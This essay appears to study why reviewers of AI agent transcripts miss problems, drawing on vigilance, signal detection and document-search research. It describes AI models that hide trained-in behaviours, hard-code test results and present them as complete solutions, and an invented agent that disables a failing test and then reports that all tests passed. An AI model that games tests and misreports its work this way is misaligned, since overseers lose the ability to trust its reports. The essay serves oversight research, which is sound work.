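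So the researchers changed the representation. They stopped searching for certain phrases and had a language model read each transcript and choose one of four labels: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal, or persistent refusal with no attempt at the task. The model had to read the whole transcript because an agent can refuse at first and comply later. The researchers tried this on ten transcripts, then on twenty, and found that the model sometimes carried on with the hacking exercise instead of grading it, so they rewrote the prompt to prevent this.

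One of the researchers then labelled a quarter of the dataset by hand, and the scanner chose the same label 99% of the time. While reviewing these results, they noticed agents that gave up, claiming the exercise was unsolvable or the test environment was faulty. The researchers widened the definition of indirect refusal to include agents that abandon a task as unsolvable, and ran the scanner again.

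The 1993 paper calls cases like these, which fit none of the labels well, "residue." The new definition is debatable because an agent that blames the test environment may be right. On InterCode, missing software packages were a real obstacle. Before counting such a run as a refusal, a reviewer would have to check whether the exercise could be solved in that environment.

Dubois and colleagues counted refusals for each model, but they don't estimate how much higher the scores would have been without them. They suggest rerunning the refused exercises, which would test this directly. They also describe the collection as 400 attempts in one place and 1,247 transcripts in another, and identify the scanner as GPT-5 in one sentence and Sonnet 4 in the next. The example is therefore better evidence of how such an investigation unfolds than of how accurate the scanner was.

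### Clear evidence, wrong conclusion

On Cybench, a few transcripts were enough to suggest a plausible explanation, but *AuditBench* shows that investigators can have direct evidence and still miss what it means. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it when asked. The investigators were not people but AI agents running Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. They questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. Another language model judged whether any guess was right.

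Investigators who could only chat with the model succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Those who could also read summaries of 50 conversations between Petri, an automated auditing tool, and the model succeeded in 30.9%.

One of the models became far more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The summaries described this directly, but investigators misread it as sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. Sycophancy is a well-known fault in language models and could explain an enthusiastic reply, but it doesn't explain why the enthusiasm kept rising, which was the behaviour they were supposed to find. They failed to identify it even with ten guesses.

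Another model hard-coded the expected test results for impossible programming problems and presented this as a complete solution. A tool that examines a model's internal activity pointed investigators to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The investigators then asked generic questions about puzzles and code, but never probed for hard-coded tests. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that it is easy to check a hypothesis but hard to come up with the right one among many possibilities.

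The summaries also changed what investigators looked for. Investigators who read them questioned the model about a third as often as those without them. In half of these runs, they used the questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which the other investigators almost never raised. Investigators with summaries were better at finding a model that deferred to users even when the users were wrong (41 of 64 runs, versus 17 without), but worse at finding one that withheld information to protect animals (37 of 64, versus 60).

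Human reviewers who start from a scanner's summaries might be steered the same way, but the study can't show this. People may be better at noticing when a familiar label doesn't quite fit, and Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable agents may also make better use of their tools. A simple test would be to give human reviewers the summaries of the increasingly enthusiastic model and see what they conclude.

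### What analysts do over ten weeks

The main criticism of the 2005 model is that it gives too little detail about how analysts work. Kang and Stasko (2014), in *Characterizing the intelligence analysis process through a longitudinal field study*, accept that it describes the activities broadly and has guided the design of software. To add detail, they followed three teams of intelligence students at Mercyhurst College for ten weeks. Each team worked on a question for a client, such as which characteristics are typical of insiders who threaten a defence department.

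The teams and their clients spent about three weeks agreeing on the question. The teams then drew a map of the issues they needed to research, with the question in the middle. Members took different topics, put their sources in a shared library and commented on one another's drafts. In the ninth week, they were still collecting material while analyzing and writing, and Kang and Stasko often couldn't tell which phase a team was in.

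The 2005 diagram has no step for negotiating the question or dividing up the work, both of which these teams did. It also places the schema after the evidence file, but the teams started their map before they had collected much evidence. That order is closer to the 1993 account, in which the search for a representation comes first.

The students' instructor told the researchers that most analysts never write such a map down, even though it influences their judgements far more than the data do. Writing it down lets a team see where its members disagree. Two transcript reviewers with different ideas of what counts as a refusal could work for days before noticing the difference, and a reviewer's own standard may also shift during that time.

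Baber and colleagues (2015), in *Collaborative sense making*, also found that the work was less orderly than a sequence of steps. In an exercise run once with conference participants and once with military intelligence personnel, analysts often explored the data in parallel and overlapping ways.

These studies have limits. Kang and Stasko's students didn't have to deal with security clearances or bureaucracy, though their instructor saw little difference between their methods and those of professionals. The researchers acted as the client for one team. They watched only about three hours of meetings and otherwise relied on interviews and the pages the teams wrote. Still, they followed work as it happened, whereas Pirolli's analysts described past assignments from memory, and people may remember their work as tidier than it was.

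Pirolli calls the model "notional" and stresses that analysts loop back often, so overlapping phases don't contradict it. But if analysts can go from any step to any other, almost any sequence of activity fits the model, and watching analysts can hardly prove it wrong.

It seems more useful as a checklist for finding where a review has gone wrong. The first Cybench scanner failed because its definition of a refusal was too narrow, and running the same search on more transcripts would not have fixed that. The AuditBench investigators already had the evidence they needed about the enthusiastic model, so more summaries of the same kind would probably not have helped.

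In *Iceberg Sensemaking*, Berret and Munzner (2022) object to the basic assumptions about knowledge behind earlier models. They compare data to the visible tip of an iceberg, with schemas underneath. Some schemas are explicit, like the columns of a table. Others are tacit and come from both the people who produced the data and the analyst. For example, a pass-or-fail score reflects its designer's view of what counts as success, and a reviewer who sorts transcripts by that score adopts this view, perhaps without noticing.

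The 2005 diagram also does not include a simpler failure, in which a reviewer opens the right transcript and knows what to look for but overlooks the crucial action while reading.

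## Laboratory experiments on attention and rare targets

Psychologists have studied this kind of monitoring since the Second World War, mostly with lights, sounds and pictures. Participants know what the target looks like and often have it in plain view, but still miss some. They tend to miss more as a session goes on, and to miss a larger share when targets are rare. Even a fully alert person can have good reason to miss most rare targets, though both patterns look like tiredness.

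### Watching a clock for two hours

During World War II, British radar observers on long flights over the Bay of Biscay missed more German submarines the longer they watched their screens. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. He had people watch a clock hand that moved in regular steps and press a button whenever it made a double jump. According to Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock*, the hand made about 12 double jumps per half-hour, and people usually watched for two hours.

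*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Research Council chapter about tank crews, reports that accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more slowly. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. In many later experiments, the full decline occurred within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15.

Mackworth also tried to prevent the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of research, reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or eliminated the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In a later experiment, a 30-second interruption every five minutes also greatly reduced the decline.

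More demanding tasks give mixed results. When people had to monitor three displays at once, their detection fell from the first signal onwards. But in several experiments with 6 to 36 sources of signals, detection hardly fell over several hours, although people missed some signals throughout. Nobody has fully explained the difference, so it is hard to predict from these experiments how quickly a transcript reader's attention would fade.

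### Sensitivity and criterion

A detection rate can fall for at least two reasons, which signal detection theory separates. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) gives a short introduction to the theory. The theory represents a person's impression of each item as a number x, which for a reviewer would be how suspicious an action looks. Some harmless items look more suspicious than some targets, so the two groups overlap. In the simplest version, x follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, centred on 0 for harmless items and on d′ for targets.

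The distance d′ is the person's sensitivity, or how well they can tell the two groups apart. The criterion is the value of x above which they answer "target". A correct "target" answer is a hit, and a wrong one is a false alarm.

With a sensitivity (d′) of 2 and a criterion of 1, halfway between the target and non-target distributions, a person detects 84% of targets and raises false alarms on 16% of non-targets. If sensitivity drops to 1 and the criterion stays halfway, hits fall to 69% and false alarms rise to 31%. If sensitivity stays at 2 and the criterion rises to 2, hits fall to 50% and false alarms fall to 2%. Because hits fall in both cases, someone has to record false alarms as well to tell which change occurred.

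The best criterion depends on prevalence. Let p be the prevalence and φ the height of the standard bell curve. To make as few errors as possible, a person should answer "target" whenever

p × φ(x − d′) > (1 − p) × φ(x)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

x > d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p) / d′

If a miss costs k times as much as a false alarm, p on the left of the first inequality becomes kp, and the rule becomes

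x > d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/(kp)) / d′

The table applies this to 10,000 items with d′ = 2.

| Prevalence | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best criterion | Hits | False alarms among 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1.00 | 84% | 793 |
| 10% | 1 | 2.10 | 46% | 161 |
| 1% | 1 | 3.30 | 10% | 5 |
| 1% | 10 | 2.15 | 44% | 158 |
| 1% | 99 | 1.00 | 84% | 1,571 |

In the third row, the person misses 90 of 100 targets and makes 95 errors in all. With the criterion from the first row, they would miss only 16 targets but raise 1,571 false alarms. So even a perfectly rested person should miss nine targets in ten if they count every error equally. In a safety review, a miss is usually worse than a false alarm, because a colleague can dismiss a false alarm with a second look, but perhaps no one will ever reopen a transcript that a reviewer has passed as clean.

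### What changes during a long session

Psychologists have argued since 1963 about which of the two changes explains the vigilance decrement. That year, Broadbent and Gregory found that people's criterion rose, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity fell. Parasuraman later concluded that sensitivity falls only when items arrive quickly and people must compare each one with a standard held in memory. A reviewer who has to remember an instruction from the top of a transcript makes a similar comparison, but at their own pace.

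A 1995 analysis by See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found a loss of sensitivity in the vast majority. Thomson and colleagues objected that false alarms are often close to zero from the start, so they have no room to fall. If participants' criterion for reporting a target then rises, only hits fall, which looks like a loss of sensitivity.

To test this, they asked people to pick out words for four-legged creatures. One group also saw occasional words for other creatures, which are easier to mistake for targets. When the researchers compared the targets with only these near-misses, the criterion still rose but the loss of sensitivity disappeared. Klein and Feltmate accept that some measured losses are artefacts, but think rejecting all of them goes too far.

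The criterion may rise because people start out expecting too many targets. An analysis of 30 studies found strong support for this explanation, with people answering "target" too often at first and then less often, to match the real rate. In that case, part of the decline comes from learning. Broadbent suspected that the recovery after a rest is also a change of criterion, so improvement after a break doesn't prove that the person was tired.

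People can also stop paying attention for a while. During these lapses they produce neither hits nor false alarms, which is hard to distinguish from a mixture of the other two changes. When researchers reanalysed one large dataset with a method that allows for lapses, they found evidence for lapses instead of a loss of sensitivity. *Error-prone states in visual search*, a reanalysis of several search experiments, found that errors cluster, especially when people get no feedback. If reviewers are similar, a team that discovers one missed problem should recheck the transcripts that the same person read just before and after it.

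### Rare targets

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search pictures of scattered objects, somewhat like the contents of a bag at an airport. They missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. When targets were rare, people also gave up sooner on empty pictures, which suggested that they were quitting before they had looked properly. Psychologists call the rise in misses the low-prevalence effect.

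In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) suspected that many of these misses happened because people accidentally pressed the wrong key. Twenty people each searched 1,400 times for a tool among toys, fruit, clothing and birds. Half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Prevalence | Missed without the correction key | Missed with it |
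|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Participants had evidently seen many of the tools but had already pressed "absent" out of habit. They averaged less than three seconds per picture, and a reviewer who spends minutes on a transcript is much less likely to make this slip. Letting reviewers change an earlier verdict in the transcript viewer is still an easy precaution, especially for those who click quickly through short flagged extracts.

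Slips don't explain all misses. In a 2007 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues with simulated baggage X-rays, misses rose considerably as prevalence fell from 50% to 2%, mainly because people adopted a stricter criterion for reporting a target. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people at prevalences of 10% and 50% and attributed the misses mainly to lapses of attention. If they are right, a stricter criterion explains fewer misses than the 2007 result suggests, and remedies that keep people engaged are more important.

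A type of problem can also be fairly common even when each form of it is rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study by Mitroff and Biggs of a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, a group of 30 items. Similarly, if 2% of transcripts contain reward hacking, any particular trick may appear in only one in a thousand.

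### Rare attacks in email

Of these experiments, the one in *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) is the closest to ordinary office work. Participants did a simulated clerical job with 300 emails, some containing sensitive personal information. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, and accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of prevalence, so each halving of the attack rate reduced accuracy by about the same amount. Sawyer and Hancock describe a "prevalence paradox" in which people get worse at catching the attacks that get through an automatic filter as the filter gets better at removing them.

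Scanners could create the same difficulty for transcript reviewers. In the earlier example of 5,000 transcripts, a scanner flagged 200. Serious false reports appeared in 30% of the flagged transcripts and 0.83% of the rest. Suppose a reviewer with d′ = 2 reads everything and sets a separate criterion for each pile to minimise errors. By the formula above, they would recognise 72% of the problems in the flagged pile but only 8% in the other, or about 43 of 60 and 3 of 40. If they assumed they had found every problem, they would estimate the scanner's recall at about 93%, when it is 60%. A team can avoid this by mixing the two piles and hiding the flags, so that the reviewer applies one criterion to everything.

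### Feedback can reverse the effect

When targets become rare, people can become stricter or more lenient, depending on whether they get feedback. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021), people judged whether dots on a scale from blue to purple were blue. Partway through, the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10%. People who learned after each answer whether they were right became stricter about what counted as blue, while those who didn't get this feedback became more lenient. Sensitivity hardly changed in either group.

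Lyu and colleagues suggest that people with feedback answer "blue" less often because they notice that more of their errors are now false alarms, while people without feedback notice only that they rarely answer "blue" and compensate by answering it more often. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, found a similar pattern when people searched for a letter T among Ls. With feedback, they missed more targets at 20% prevalence than at 80%. Without feedback, the lower prevalence didn't reliably increase misses, but it did increase false alarms.

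Transcript reviewers seldom learn whether their verdicts were right, so these results suggest that they may start to count trivial things as problems when serious ones are scarce. An earlier study by Levari and colleagues found this drift even when people judged whether scientific experiments were unethical, a task closer to transcript review than judging dots. It would be unwise to rely on this drift to prevent misses, though, because Fleck and Mitroff also gave no feedback, and the people who couldn't correct their answers still missed far more rare tools than common ones.

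The timing of feedback also seems to matter. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, people who had feedback first tended to stay strict about reporting targets after it stopped. A reviewer trained on a batch with very few problems might therefore require too much evidence before flagging a problem in the real review.

### Missing the second problem

The transcript of the invented run where an agent disabled a test contains two problems, the edit and the false report at the end. A reviewer who notices the edit might record it and move on. Radiologists have studied this kind of error for over 50 years under the name "satisfaction of search", according to a review by Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*. Someone who has found one abnormality in an image becomes more likely to miss another. Cognitive scientists use the newer name "subsequent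 search misses" because satisfaction with the first find is only one possible reason.

The size of the subsequent search miss effect is uncertain. Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020), in *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses*, show that the usual way of measuring it is biased. When they corrected for this bias in two of their own datasets, the modest effects were no longer statistically significant.

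A comparison of this kind can mislead. Suppose people find an easy target 90% of the time and a hard one 50% of the time, which averages 70%. If both are present and finding one doesn't affect finding the other, people find at least one in 95% of cases and both in 45%, so they find the second target in 47% of the cases where they found a first. The drop from 70% to 47% occurs only because the target left over is usually the hard one.

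Even without any such effect, a reviewer who stops at the first problem will miss any that come later. That is acceptable if the team only wants to know which transcripts contain a problem, but a team that counts each kind of problem will undercount those that tend to appear late, such as false closing reports.

Vague targets are a better-documented difficulty. In an experiment in *How did I miss that?* (2017), people looked for specific items and for anything belonging to a broader category. They missed 3.6% of the specific targets and 36.6% of the categorical ones. The study was designed to imitate radiologists who overlook signs of one disease while looking for another. An instruction to look for "anything wrong" in a transcript is broader still, so a reviewer may do better with a few definite questions, such as whether the agent edited a test. However, these questions can only cover kinds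 of problems that someone has already thought of.

### Remedies

Breaks are the best-supported remedy for a decline during a session, and they can be short, as the 30-second interruptions show. Teams can also rotate people between reading and other work. In a simulation of sentry duty, soldiers became slower to detect targets over three hours, and the researchers recommended shifts of an hour or less. But even a rested reviewer can apply too strict a criterion for rare problems.

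In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce the low-prevalence effect, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Having two people search together didn't help, nor did forcing people to respond more slowly. The only method that worked was interrupting the search for rare targets with short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback. This also raised false alarms, as signal detection theory predicts when people lower their criterion for reporting a target. *Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract the effects of low prevalence* (Kunar, Rich and Wolfe, 2010) reports that splitting the search into smaller parts didn't reduce the effect.

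A more recent version spreads the planted targets through the work. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), people searching for rare letters missed fewer of them when the researchers added trials with known targets, followed by feedback. When there were two kinds of rare target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often that kind had been planted. A team that plants only disabled tests may therefore get better at spotting disabled tests but not false reports.

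To raise prevalence from 2% to 10% in a collection of 5,000 transcripts, a team would need to plant about 444 transcripts with known problems, which adds 9% more reading. For a reviewer with d′ = 2 who minimises errors, this would raise the expected number of real problems found from 17 to 46 out of 100, and false alarms from about 8 to 88. The gain assumes that reviewers fully adjust their criterion to the new prevalence, which real people may not do.

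The

 time reviewers take to read planted problems could instead go to a second review of real transcripts. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) compared planted cases with having two people screen each image, and the planted cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening. One advantage of planted problems over a second reader is that the team knows the right answers, so it can measure how many problems its reviewers miss. If the team spreads planted problems evenly through a session and records false alarms as well as hits, it can also start to distinguish the causes of those misses. A fall in hits with a rise in false alarms points to worse discrimination, while a fall in both points to a stricter criterion or to lapses.

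The other direct way to change searchers' criterion is to tell them how much errors matter. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) reports that reward reduces the low-prevalence effect, and *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) reports a benefit from motivation. General urging seems to be less effective. Mackworth's urging failed, and a researcher from a breast-screening study warns in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* that people can't simply tell themselves that a rare target is important.

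Telling reviewers how much worse a miss is than a false alarm gives them a more definite standard. If a miss is ten times as bad, they should flag any transcript that they think has at least a one in eleven chance of containing a problem. Many people who were told only to "flag problems" would think they should be fairly sure before flagging one. These experiments don't show whether reviewers can judge such probabilities well enough to apply the standard.

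### From pictures to transcripts

The best evidence that rarity matters outside the laboratory comes from breast screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe compared how expert mammographers read the same cancers in their normal clinical work, where cancer is rare, and in a set where it was common. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that the readers missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the other set. The researchers had selected the cases for the study, so 30% is not the clinic's usual miss rate. One of the researchers estimates in Scientific American that rarity might account for about half of the cancers missed in screening.

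Fleck and Mitroff cite a large study of radiologists by Gur and colleagues (2003) in which prevalence had no significant effect on accuracy. The study took place in a laboratory, though, where radiologists may behave differently than in a busy clinic. Airport security officers show the low-prevalence effect in tests, but their miss rates on the job are harder to interpret because items in bags overlap and often lie at odd angles.

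The vigilance decrement is less likely to carry over to saved transcripts. Classic vigilance tasks use brief signals that disappear if nobody notices them. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016) points out that screening images stay in view until the reader moves on. Saved transcripts do too. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection doesn't decline when signals stay in view. His conclusion would not apply to someone who watches a live agent's actions scroll past, or to a reader who has started to skim.

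Laboratory vigilance tasks are also usually dull and undemanding. *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* (2020) gives this as a reason for caution in applying the results to office work, but suggests investigating whether people make more mistakes as they work through an inbox. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* (2023) treats the work of network security analysts, who go through long queues of mostly false alerts, as a vigilance task. It bases this on the similarity between the two and does not measure how the analysts' detection changes over a shift.

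No participants in these experiments read agent transcripts, program logs or code. The emails in Sawyer and Hancock's experiment come closest, but each could be judged more or less by itself, whereas judging action 5 in the invented run requires knowing the user's instruction. A reviewer who hasn't read that instruction has a d′ close to zero for the violation, so more rest or a lower criterion would help very little. A viewer that showed the instruction next to the edit could help a great deal.

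## Tests of analysts and lawyers searching large document collections

In most of the attention experiments, every target eventually appeared on the screen, and people missed some while looking. Analysts and lawyers can also miss a document because they never open it. A few studies have measured how often this happens in real collections where the researchers knew, or could estimate, how much there was to find.

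### Ten analysts and an exploding rocket

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5, a new European rocket, self-destructed less than a minute after launch. It carried four uninsured scientific satellites called Cluster. Engineers had reused guidance software from the slower Ariane 4, and the horizontal velocity value grew too large for the space the program reserved for it. The main and backup guidance units both shut down, and the flight computer processed their diagnostic messages as steering data.

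Patterson, Roth and Woods (1999), in *Aiding the Intelligence Analyst in Situations of Data Overload*, asked ten professional intelligence analysts to each prepare a short spoken briefing on when and why this accident happened and what its immediate effects were. The analysts had 7 to 30 years' experience, and their managers had picked them as among the best in their divisions, but none was working on this subject. They had sessions of three to four hours and a database of about 2,000 articles, about 60% of them directly relevant. The software offered keyword searches and lists of titles and dates, much like the tools they used at work.

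The researchers had chosen nine articles as the best in the database, all detailed accounts from credible sources and most written after the official inquiry reported in July 1996. The results cover eight analysts and leave out two others, one who researched the wrong satellite failure and one who needed a printer that wasn't working.

All eight typed a query, and if it returned too many articles, most of them added keywords until the list looked manageable. Their final lists had 22 to 419 articles. They opened between 4 and 29 of these and based the briefing on one to four. Nobody widened a search. Some said aloud that they ought to run another search, but didn't. They would have lost their sorted list, marks and window layout by running a new query, so a transcript viewer that keeps these might encourage people to search again.

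Half of the analysts relied on at least one of the nine best articles, and half relied on none.

| | Relied on at least one of the nine | Relied on none |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 4 | 4 |
| Average time spent | 78 min | 32 min |
| Average number of articles opened | 22 | 7 |
| Average number of the nine opened | 3 | 0.5 |
| False statements in spoken briefings, in total | 0 | 6 |

No analyst opened all nine of the best articles. Going by the study's tables, these articles appeared 43 times out of a possible 72 in the eight final lists, and the analysts opened them 14 times. They therefore missed 29 of the 72 while narrowing their queries and another 29 while choosing from titles. The text gives a different count for one analyst, which would shift these figures by a few. One analyst had eight of the nine on the final list and opened none. The titles were little help in picking out the best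 articles. "Ariane 5 Failure: Inquiry Board Findings" was a one-paragraph abstract, while "Board Faults Ariane 5 Software" was one of the nine.

A keyword can also narrow a search in a way the searcher doesn't intend. Three analysts included "1996" in their queries, presumably to describe the accident. Only 14 to 27% of the articles they retrieved were from after 1996, compared with 33 to 44% for four of the other analysts. Some of the later articles corrected errors in the earlier ones.

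Patterson, Roth and Woods (2001) attribute the difference between the groups to persistence in a journal version of the study, *Predicting Vulnerabilities in Computer-Supported Inferential Analysis under Data Overload*. They checked nine other explanations, including experience and search technique, and found little support for them. But persistence can't fully explain the difference, because the more successful group also opened a higher share of good articles. Of the 86 articles that group opened, 12 were among the best (14%), compared with 2 of the 28 opened by the other group (7%). Much of that gap comes from one analyst who already knew that reused guidance software was to blame. He searched for "software & guidance" and got 66 articles, including seven of the nine best. The study had so few participants, grouped after the fact, that it can't separate persistence from luck or prior knowledge,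 and the researchers call their statistics suggestive.

The deadline doesn't explain much either, since the analysts stopped after 24 to 96 minutes. They mostly stopped when they could answer every part of the question, and several treated the task as a minor briefing. That seems a sensible way to ration effort, but their answers could still be wrong.

### How a wrong briefing came about

One analyst told the researchers that a mechanical fault had destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket, when the cause was a software failure. His first query returned 250 articles. He added "lost", which left 42, and then "rocket", which left 29, including none of the nine best articles. He glanced at an article about the next Ariane 5 flight that mentioned the software failure. Then he found a report from the day after the explosion, said "here is the event" and read it carefully. It said that the engine nozzles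 had swivelled abnormally and broken off, but not why, because nobody knew yet. Rockets usually fail for mechanical reasons, so he assumed this one had too.

He rated his confidence at three out of five because he hadn't confirmed the story elsewhere. When the researchers asked him to show how he would increase his confidence, he read further and corrected himself. While reading, he opened the article about the next flight for a third time and wasn't sure whether he had seen it before. Analysts use the term "creeping validity" for the danger that one source starts to look like several.

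Two other analysts read the same pair of articles, which contradicted each other about why the rocket had swerved. One noticed the contradiction and chose the account that was later, untranslated and from a source he trusted more. The other reached the second article while wondering why testing hadn't caught the error, and showed no sign of noticing the contradiction. This analyst was "very confident" because "Everybody agrees", and also reported that the Cluster programme was over. Two articles from the summer of 1996 had suggested it was, but the programme later rebuilt all four satellites.

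None of the analysts based their confidence on whether they had looked for later updates. They could infer little about the articles they hadn't opened from agreement among the ones they had. Similarly, a reviewer who reads ten transcripts from a batch and finds the same innocent explanation in each learns little about the rest, especially if all ten came from one search term.

### Lawyers who thought they had found 75%

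Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, studied lawyers who were trying to be thorough, unlike the analysts, who knew they were taking a shortcut. The lawyers were defending a company in a dispute over the construction of the San Francisco area's rail network. They could use an IBM program called STAIRS to search the evidence, which was just under 40,000 documents, or about 350,000 pages.

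Two lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals who knew the case turned these into queries. For each request, the lawyer read the results and could ask for as many more searches as they liked. The search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that it was satisfactory, meaning they believed it had found more than 75% of the relevant documents.

The researchers then sampled documents that the searches had not retrieved, choosing from parts of the collection likely to contain relevant ones, such as documents matching all but one of the keywords. They gave these to the lawyers without saying where the documents came from. Across the 40 requests they measured, recall averaged 20% and ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%. True recall may have been lower, because the parts they didn't sample may have contained more relevant documents.

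Average precision was 79%, so lawyers found about four in five of the results useful. Blair (1996), in *STAIRS Redux*, thinks this misled them, because finding plenty of material creates the illusion that little remains hidden. He calls this the "fallacy of abundance", a phrase borrowed from the information scientist Don Swanson. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Requests that satisfied a lawyer at the first attempt had somewhat higher precision (85%), but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

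The searches failed mainly because people describe the same thing in different words. One request concerned an accident. The company's critics used that word, but people who were involved, and perhaps to blame, wrote of an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". The minutes of one meeting opened with "We all know why we're here." On another request, the researchers started from the phrase "trap correction" and found that other documents called it the "wire warp", the "shunt correction system", the "Roman circle method" and the "air truck". They gave up after more than 40 hours of searching, with no reason to think they had found every name.

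Adding keywords makes this worse. Suppose a query requires five words, and each has a 70% chance of appearing in a relevant document, independently of the others. The query then finds

0.7⁵ ≈ 17%

of the relevant documents. Blair and Maron's own calculation is far gloomier. They also multiply by the chance that the searcher thinks of each word, which gives 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%. That seems too pessimistic, because a searcher who doesn't think of a word simply leaves it out, and the shorter query finds more. Words on one subject also tend to appear together, which helps, and searchers can run several queries.

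To test whether the paralegals were responsible for the low recall, the researchers had the lawyers repeat five searches themselves. The lawyers' average recall was 15%, compared with 11% for the paralegals on the same requests, which was not a significant improvement. Salton (1986), in a passage that Blair quotes, objected that recall this low was typical of working systems, and even fairly good. If he was right, STAIRS was no worse than most working systems, but the lawyers were just as wrong about how much they had found.

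Some of this is out of date, because reviewers now have scanners that search by meaning, and a language model can recognise an "unfortunate situation" as an accident. But an agent that has switched off a test may describe this just as evasively, writing that it "adjusted the test configuration", or not mention it at all. Better software also doesn't show searchers how much they have missed. The lawyers knew the case well, cared about the result and could search for as long as they wanted, but still overestimated their recall almost fourfold.

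### Reading everything, or letting software rank it

The traditional alternative to searching is to have lawyers read every document. In computer-ranked review, which lawyers usually call technology-assisted review, they read only some of the documents. In a common version, a lawyer marks a set of documents as relevant or not, and software learns from those decisions and ranks the rest. The lawyer then reads from the top, and each new decision can improve the ranking.

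*Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, 2010) compared people with software on documents that 225 lawyers had already sorted for the US Department of Justice. Two new teams of professional reviewers each reviewed a sample of 5,000 documents, and two companies ran the collection through their software. The new teams agreed with each other on about 70% of the documents, and with the original lawyers on 72% and 76%. Each company's software agreed with the original lawyers on about 83%.

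Like accuracy, agreement can mislead when relevant documents are scarce. If two reviewers each flag 100 of 1,000 transcripts, and 50 of those are the same, they agree on 90% of all the transcripts but on only a third of the 150 that either flagged. Software can also score well on agreement partly by flagging fewer documents.

OrcaTec (2010), Roitblat's company, argues that if having lawyers review documents is reasonable, then so is using any system that performs as well as they do. That may be enough for a court deciding whether a search was reasonable, but it is less reassuring for a safety review, where human performance may be too low a standard.

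Grossman and Cormack (2011) had a better standard for comparison in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*. Using data from a 2009 public competition in legal search, they found that two teams using computer-assisted methods did better than the competition's official assessors would have done by reading the whole collection. According to JD Supra's *The Study That Proved AI Can Make The Legal Case*, recall was similar, but the computer-assisted approach was far more precise. The manual reviewers missed between 20% and 75% of the relevant documents. The computer-assisted results come from two skilled competition teams, so they don't establish how well a typical team would do.

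A reviewer who misses a document in these studies may have overlooked something, or may have read it properly and disagreed with the person who set the standard. If the two share only half of their positive verdicts, the reviewer's measured recall will be about 50% however carefully they read. JD Supra reports that only 4% of the documents missed in Grossman and Cormack's study were open to argument and nearly all the rest were plain errors or misreadings, which makes it hard to explain the misses as differences of opinion.

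Barnett and Godjevac, consultants at the software company Autonomy, found low agreement between teams reviewing the same legal documents and recommended statistical quality checks. Blair's two lawyers, by contrast, hardly ever changed their own judgments when they unknowingly received the same documents again, sometimes months later, and they never switched one from relevant to irrelevant or back. They were judging whether a document would help them defend their own case, which is a much more definite question than a hired team usually gets. Transcript reviewers would probably agree more often if they knew what decision their labels were for.

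Computer ranking is weak at finding new kinds of problem. Software that learns from confirmed cases of disabled tests will put similar transcripts at the top, but nothing in its training would lead it to rank an invented interview answer highly if nobody has labelled one yet. Lawyers can tolerate this because they usually know what the case is about.

### Heuer's matrix

A reader who has the right documents can still draw the wrong conclusion, as the analyst with the mechanical fault did. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, wrote *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* largely about errors of this kind. His former colleague Jack Davis, in an introduction reproduced in *Review of Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2023), writes that Heuer aimed to help analysts compensate for the mind's limitations when information is ambiguous and circumstances keep changing. Heuer's best-known remedy is analysis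 of competing hypotheses, which is meant to reduce confirmation bias.

People who look for evidence that fits their favourite explanation may not notice that it fits the others equally well. In Heuer's method, the analyst first lists all the reasonable hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who see things differently, and then lists the important evidence, including expected evidence that is missing. The analyst puts both into a table and takes one piece of evidence at a time, checking which hypotheses it fits.

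Here is the method applied to the invented run, in which an agent switched off a failing test and then reported that all tests passed.

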